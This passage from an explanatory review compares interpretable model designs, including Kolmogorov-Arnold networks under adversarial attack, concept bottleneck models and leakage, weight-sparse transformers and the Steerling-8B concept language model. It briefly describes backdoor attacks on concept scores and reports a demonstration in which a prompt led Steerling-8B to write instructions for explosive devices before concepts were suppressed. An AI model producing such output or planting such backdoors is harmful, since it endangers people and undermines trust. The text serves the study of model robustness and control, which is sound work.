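The fully connected KAN looked much more robust than the ordinary network under the one-step attack, but it got every digit wrong under AutoAttack. This KAN's loss was also still climbing steadily when the iterative attacks stopped, while the losses of other networks had levelled off. Alter and colleagues count this in the KAN's favour, but it could equally mean that the attacks needed more steps.

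The evidence for robustness is stronger for the convolutional KAN, which kept some accuracy under every attack. But this advantage disappeared on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where PGD with a permitted change of 8/255 reduced all six undefended convolutional networks (three KANs and three ordinary ones) to 0% accuracy.

The best evidence for KANs comes from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. After this training, the convolutional KANs got 31% to 36% of CIFAR-10 images right under PGD, compared with 21% to 25% for the ordinary networks. Without an attack, all six networks got between 64% and 67% right. The KANs also did better against attacks that use only a network's outputs, so misleading gradients probably don't explain the whole gap.

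Other comparisons favour ordinary networks or depend on the attack. Meymani and Razavi-Far summarise several of them:

- Ostanin and colleagues found that an ordinary network was more robust than a KAN on handwritten digits, under random noise and under both one-step attacks and PGD.
- Ibrahum and colleagues found that a standard KAN was generally less robust than an ordinary network on traffic signs. When they put KAN layers into an image design known as a Mixer, it became more robust than the original Mixer.
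- Djosic and colleagues compared an ordinary network with four kinds of KAN on handwritten digits. The ordinary network did best under noise and the one-step attack. Under PGD, it and the simplest KAN did worst.

The last result is odd because PGD is normally the stronger attack. PGD may have got stuck on the more complicated KANs, as Dong and colleagues suspect it did with their finer grids.

A difference in training could also explain some of the disagreement. Sestak added random noise to the astronomical data until the signal was five times as strong as the noise. The KAN's accuracy fell to 85.7% and the ordinary network's to 76.6%. When Sestak trained the ordinary network with a penalty on large weights, chosen so that the two networks were about equally accurate on clean data, its accuracy under the same noise rose to 86.2%. The KAN's apparent advantage also disappeared on a second astronomical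 dataset.

These tests used random noise, so they don't show that the same penalty would protect against an attacker. They do show that researchers comparing architectures can mistake the effect of a penalty for the effect of an architecture. Dong and colleagues mention a weight penalty specifically for their KANs. If they trained the ordinary networks without one, the penalty could account for part of their result. Alter and colleagues used the same penalty for both kinds of network, though it may not suit both equally well.

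### KAN-Robust-Bench

In August 2026, Meymani and Razavi-Far published KAN-Robust-Bench, a benchmark of three image classifiers with KAN layers. KAN-Mixers uses them in a Mixer, KANICE adds them to a convolutional network, and PoolKANNeXt combines KAN blocks with convolution and pooling, which averages neighbouring values. They trained each model on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, using normal training, adversarial training, randomized smoothing and interval bound propagation. They averaged the attack results over five runs.

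This table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Model | Normal training: no attack | Normal training: PGD | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-Mixers | 76.2% | 7.7% | 74.4% | 41.5% |
| KANICE | 85.1% | 7.1% | 84.6% | 38.7% |
| PoolKANNeXt | 85.8% | 2.6% | 85.3% | 54.8% |

Adversarial training helped greatly against PGD and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most two percentage points. More PGD steps hardly changed the results. But the training worked less well against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a change of small total length instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Under that attack, adversarial training raised PoolKANNeXt's accuracy from 26.9% to 31.2% and lowered KANICE's from 27.8% to 20.7%.

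The benchmark's certified accuracies are much higher than its accuracies under attack, partly because the certificates cover much smaller changes. With randomized smoothing, PoolKANNeXt had a certified accuracy of 79.8% at 8/255, but its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was only 11.8%. The certificate covers changes with a total Euclidean length of up to 8/255, while the attack can change each of an image's 3,072 values by that amount, for a total length up to 55 times as large.

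PoolKANNeXt's average certified radius of 1.18 is hard to accept. At the noise level Meymani and Razavi-Far used, 0.25, a radius that large would require more than 99.999% of an image's noisy copies to get the same answer. They report using 64 copies per image, and even if all 64 agreed, that would support a radius of only about 0.3 with 99.9% confidence.

KAN-Robust-Bench doesn't include an ordinary network for comparison, and its models contain so many other components that one can't attribute their weaknesses to the KAN layers. The attacks show that learned curves don't make an image classifier safe, but not whether the same classifier would do better or worse with ordinary layers instead of KAN layers.

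## Networks built from named concepts or sparse parts

Each curve in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network is easy to plot, but a network for photographs has far too many curves for anyone to read. Two other designs leave less to inspect. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a short list of quantities that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour", and then computes its output only from those. A weight-sparse network has nearly all its weights set to zero, so a person has some chance of tracing the rest.

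### The concept bottleneck, step by step

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an old idea and applied it to grading arthritis from knee X-rays and identifying birds from photographs. The model has two parts:

concepts = g(x)

answer = f(concepts)

Here g is a deep network that turns the image x into one score per concept, and f is a much smaller model that predicts the answer from those scores alone. The knee model uses ten concepts that radiologists already assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The bird model uses 112 yes-or-no attributes to identify which of 200 species is shown. The training images must be labeled with both the concepts and the answer, but the trained model takes only the image as input.

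Suppose f is the following rule (the weights are invented):

grade = 0.2 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

If g gives a knee 2 for narrowing and 3 for bone spurs, the grade is 0.2 + 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.4. A radiologist who decides from the X-ray that the "spurs" are a flaw in the image can set that score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.2. This correction changes one prediction without changing the model, unlike the edit to the asthma curve, which changed the pneumonia model for every patient.

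Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. The joint method minimises

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. The knee column gives the typical size of a mistake in grades (the root mean square error), and the bird column gives the share of birds that the model misidentified.

| Training method | Knees | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: f learns from the true concept values | 0.435 | 24.0% |
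| Sequential: g learns first, then f learns from g's scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint: both parts learn together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, using concepts lowered accuracy by at least 2.4 percentage points.

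To test whether an ordinary network contains the same concepts anyway, the team tried to extract them after training by fitting a linear model to the network's activations. The linear model got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

### What corrections achieve

To test corrections, the team simulated an expert who replaces a predicted concept with its recorded value. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so the simulated expert is fairly realistic. But no radiologist worked with the model, and Koh and colleagues say careful human studies would be needed to show that a radiologist and the model together outperform either alone.

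Corrections also improved the bird results, but that test was easier than it sounds. The team had cleaned up the attribute labels by majority vote, so all birds of the same species have the same 112 values. A simulated expert who supplies those values is in effect describing the species, which nearly gives away the answer. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic.

Corrections helped less when the team replaced the small network f in the knee model with a linear rule, which is easier to read, and they couldn't explain why. When they set λ to 0.01 for knees, so that the concepts counted for little in training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. That model's concept scores didn't match their names very well, and f had learned to use the scores as they were.

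### Scores that carry more than their names

Researchers call this problem leakage. A concept score leaks when it contains information that its name doesn't describe. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the answer, and I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

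For example, suppose two equally common species both have yellow legs, and g gives "yellow legs" a score of 0.9 for the first species and 0.7 for the second. A reader would take both scores as a yes, but f can tell the species apart perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.8. The score therefore carries one full bit of information about which of the two species is in the picture, even though the true attribute carries none. If an expert confirms the yellow legs by setting the score to 1, f can no longer separate the two species.

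*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict that a person is male. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model relies on age. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal the mistake, since leakage tends to improve the model's answers.

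Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the leak in the yellow-legs example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses models that do this, but describes it as an ad hoc fix. Its main criticism is that the usual method only trains each score to predict its concept, and doesn't prevent the score from carrying other information too.

Leakage is harder to measure than to define. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the task leakage of four designs, with a single training run each. The original bottleneck scored 0.052, and two later designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002, but this low score is misleading because ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) note that the stability of their measure depends on the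 classifier used to estimate it. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

### Random words as concepts

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method, VLG-CBM, on the 200 bird species using random words as its concepts. The method still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary black box, and it needed only one or two of those words per prediction. This suggests that its accuracy doesn't depend on the concepts being meaningful.

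The labelling caused this, because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in pictures of those species. If it assigns the word "teapot" only to crows, only pictures of crows can get a positive label for "teapot", so a network that learns to predict "teapot" learns to recognise crows. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept across all the images, accuracy fell sharply with both real and random words. Real words then gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones, but only when each prediction used few concepts.

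Leakage can also come from having too many concepts. Suppose the black box's last layer contains two features, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" measure

s₁ = a + b

s₂ = a − b

A linear classifier can recover a as (s₁ + s₂)/2 and b as (s₁ − s₂)/2, so it can do everything with s₁ and s₂ that it could do with the original features, whatever s₁ and s₂ are named. Earlier studies cited by De Santis and colleagues found that a bottleneck can preserve the black box's accuracy in this way once it has about half as many concepts as the black box has features. Recovering the original features requires combining many concepts, so limiting how many can contribute to a prediction makes this harder.

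### Concepts taken from the network itself

De Santis and colleagues, who did the work at MIT, also propose a new way to choose concepts. A list that an expert or a chatbot writes in advance may leave out what the task requires, or include things that no photograph can show. (Chatbots had suggested "warm to the touch" as a concept for pictures of skin.) Their method starts from what a trained black box has already learned:

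1. Fit a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the black box's internal numbers from a list in which only a few entries are nonzero at a time. Each entry is a candidate concept.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that don't, and ask it to name the difference without using the name of a class.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether the concept is present in about 1,000 images.
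4. Train a concept layer on those labels, then a linear classifier with few nonzero weights on the concept scores.

To control leakage, they count how many concepts a decision depends on. A concept's contribution is the size of its score times its weight, and the count is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least 95% of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 10 and the first three make up 95%, so the count is three.

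The team adjusted the penalty on the weights until the count was five. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes this as restricting the model to five concepts per prediction, but five is an average over all images and classes. Some decisions depend on more than five concepts, and any number of others can supply the last 5%.

| Images | Black box | New method | Best earlier concept model tested |
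|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

All the concept models in the table have a count of five. The new method clearly beats the earlier ones, but the black box is still three to seven points ahead. De Santis told MIT News that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy remains.

The random-word test produced mixed evidence on leakage. On birds, real concepts beat random words when the model used three to five. With ten or more, random words did about as well, so the explanations were mostly uninformative. Even under strict limits on the number used, random words did much better than chance, and the team says the limit doesn't eliminate leakage.

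The first half of the model also remains a black box. In one example, the model wrongly diagnosed a basal cell carcinoma because it gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero produced the right diagnosis. A dermatologist could find and fix the error in seconds, but wouldn't learn why the network had detected nests that weren't there.

The concepts may not mean what their names suggest either. GPT-4.1 supplied both the names and the labels, so good agreement with the labels shows only that the concepts are learnable and consistent. For skin lesions, the worst-predicted tenth of the concepts had an average AUC of 0.67. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, and found that most autoencoder entries were hard to interpret, of little use for steering the model, or both.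 Concepts that users wanted were often missing.

### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested the reliability claim. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, giving each species its own kind of background. For example, all the robins might appear against the sky in the training images but on grass in the test images.

The bottleneck models were clearly more reliable, getting 48% to 50% of the test birds wrong, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. This is probably because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, while each species appears against only one. The test also suits concept models, because it changed the link between background and species but not the one between attributes and species. Koh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect an arbitrary set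 of concepts to help.

### Film music under attack

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested a concept model against deliberate attacks. The task was to predict the emotion in 360 excerpts from 110 film soundtracks. Experts had rated each excerpt for anger, fear, sadness, happiness, tenderness, valence (how pleasant it is), energy and tension.

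They compared three networks of similar design. All start from a spectrogram, a chart of each frequency's strength at each moment.

- A direct black box predicts the eight ratings from the spectrogram.
- The concept model first predicts seven musical qualities (melodiousness, articulation, rhythmic stability, rhythmic complexity, tonal stability, dissonance, and how major or minor the music is). A linear layer then turns these into the eight ratings.
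- A second black box has the same seven-number bottleneck, but training doesn't tie the numbers to any named quality.

They also made adversarially trained versions of both black boxes, and trained every network ten times from different random starting weights.

The attack works much like PGD, the step-by-step attack used on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, and is designed to maximize the squared prediction error. It could change each entry of the spectrogram by up to 0.001, in steps of 0.002, and ran for up to 1,000 steps. Because a step is twice the limit, the first one pushes practically every entry to one end of the permitted range, and later steps can only leave it there or flip it to the other end. Smaller steps might have increased the error more, although the researchers chose these settings by comparing several on separate data.

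This table gives the average correlation between predictions and expert ratings before the attack, and how much the attack increased the prediction error.

| Network | Correlation before attack | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct black box | 0.73 | Large |
| Black box with unnamed bottleneck | 0.70 | Large |
| Concept model | 0.67 | Small |
| Direct black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 | Small |
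| Unnamed bottleneck, adversarially trained | 0.66 | Small |

The concept model withstood the attack far better than either ordinary black box and about as well as the adversarially trained networks, without the extra computation of generating attacks during training. Before the attack, all five models had practically the same average error.

The difference was highly significant in a t-test against each black box (t = 13.0 and 12.1, with 359 degrees of freedom). The degrees of freedom match ten runs on each of the 36 test excerpts. Ten results for the same piece of music aren't independent, so the test overstates the certainty. Dividing the t values by the square root of 360 gives a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is still substantial.

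### Why the names may not be the cause

The concept model had the advantage of extra training data. It learned the seven qualities from 5,000 snippets of music that musicians had rated. These include the 360 film excerpts, but neither black box trained on the other 4,640 or so. The unnamed bottleneck rules out the network's shape as the explanation, but not the additional music and ratings.

The names themselves can't be the cause, because the layers before and after the seven numbers are both linear in this design. Suppose there are just two qualities, m₁ and m₂, and tension is 2m₁ + m₂. We could replace them with the unreadable mixtures s₁ = m₁ + m₂ and s₂ = m₁ − m₂, and calculate tension as 1.5s₁ + 0.5s₂. Every prediction would stay the same, under attack or not, so the scrambled network would be exactly as robust as the readable one.

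The robustness could come from the information in the musicians' ratings or from the greater variety of music. To separate these, one could train another network on the same 5,000 snippets with targets that no musician would use, such as the loudness of seven frequency bands. If that network were just as robust, the variety of music would be the better explanation.

Hoedt and colleagues call for broader tests because they studied only one model and one task. They present their study as an extension of work on images by Rasheed and colleagues (2024) to music. That earlier work compared an ordinary image network, an interpretable one and adversarially trained versions. The question about data can also arise in that comparison, because human-labelled concepts give a network information that an ordinary one doesn't get.

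An attacker can also target the concepts directly with a backdoor attack, which tampers with the training data so that a secret trigger later changes the output. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) cites a study of such attacks, *CAT* (2025).

The bottleneck makes it easy to calculate how much such an attack could change the output. If f is linear and "bone spurs" has a weight of 0.4, an attacker who raises that score by 3 raises the grade by 1.2. A one-line calculation is therefore enough to certify f against changes to the concept scores, as with the lender's rule. But the certificate doesn't cover changes to the image, which pass through g before reaching f. Limiting each prediction to about five concepts could also make f more fragile, since the linear digit classifier that used few pixels was much more brittle than the one that spread its weights over more of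 them.

### Transformers with nearly all weights at zero

A bottleneck does not explain the network that feeds into it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) try to make the inside of the network readable. In an ordinary transformer, one neuron responds to many unrelated things, and one idea is spread over many neurons. The team reasoned that a neuron with only a few connections would have less opportunity to mix unrelated things.

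Researchers trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping a smaller share as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could achieve a loss of at most 0.15 with every other part frozen at its average value. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

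The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the team did the reverse and disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task, at least by this test.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts. A person can follow the whole calculation, including the weights.

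### Two failures predicted from a circuit

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. With an invented threshold of 0.15, it behaves like this:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
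| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. This is some of the best evidence from a neural network for the inspection claim, because they worked out from the weights how the model would behave on inputs they hadn't tried.

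This does not support the reliability claim. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability. The readable model's advantage was that people could find this weakness by reading the model.

The team fully interpreted only three circuits, which it chose because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The quotation-mark circuit should be traceable without knowing the task in advance, since its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The bracket circuit would be much harder to trace this way, because its six channels have 283 connections and parts that the simplified description leaves out add another 1,217.

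A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have meanings of their own, far more than in ordinary transformers. In Lipton's terms, these models are becoming partly decomposable.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Making a model sparser without enlarging it makes it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

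The researchers don't expect this method ever to produce a frontier model. They hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

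### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, used the bottleneck approach at a much larger scale. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company announced a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It explains how the model works in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

The company first needed labels. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and used these to label more than a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible token y:

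score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y), summing over the concepts c

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't account for. For example (with invented numbers), the word "penalty" might get 2.0 from football, 0.7 from criminal law, 0.4 from concepts not named in advance and 0.1 from the remainder, for a total score of 3.2. If a user switches off football, the score drops to 1.2.

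The sum is exact, which no post-hoc explanation of an ordinary model guarantees, but it explains only the last step. The concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary transformer does most of the computation that identifies the text as being about football. The company says it doesn't claim the entire model is understandable.

It also acknowledges that concepts can leak. In its example, a concept labelled "sports" might also contain information about gender, so the label would be incomplete even though the arithmetic would still be right.

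Some of the concepts get their names only after training, because a fixed list can't cover everything in a text. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts the model learned without labels, including one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages. A prediction is more readable when more of it comes from concepts that someone has named correctly.

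Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. In the company's experiments with smaller models, the penalty for adding concepts stayed small and constant as computation increased a thousandfold, and measures of interpretability improved. The measures and tests are the company's own. These results are far more encouraging than those for weight-sparse models, partly because the goal is more modest. Guide Labs mainly explains what the result of a calculation consists of, whereas Gao and colleagues try to explain how the network does the calculation.

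### Scale, and tests of reliability

Steerling-8B is far larger than the weight-sparse transformers and the 120-million-parameter CRATE language model, but still small by the standards of the leading laboratories. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and current frontier models are much more capable. Gao and colleagues name GPT-3's level of ability as a goal for future sparse models.

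Most tests of these language models have measured whether people can read and control them, rather than whether they are more reliable than ordinary models. The closest to a reliability test is a demonstration in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), in which a prompt leads Steerling-8B to write instructions for explosive devices. The company then identifies the concepts behind the output and suppresses them, which changes the response without retraining.

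Suppressing concepts is a useful form of control, but someone has to notice the harmful output first and choose the right concepts. If information about explosives has leaked into a concept labelled "chemistry", suppressing "explosives" will not remove that information. A proper test would have attackers rephrase the request after the suppression, and would run the same attacks on an ordinary model with standard safety training. It would also check whether the model with suppressed concepts could still answer harmless chemistry questions. No independent group appears to have published such a test.
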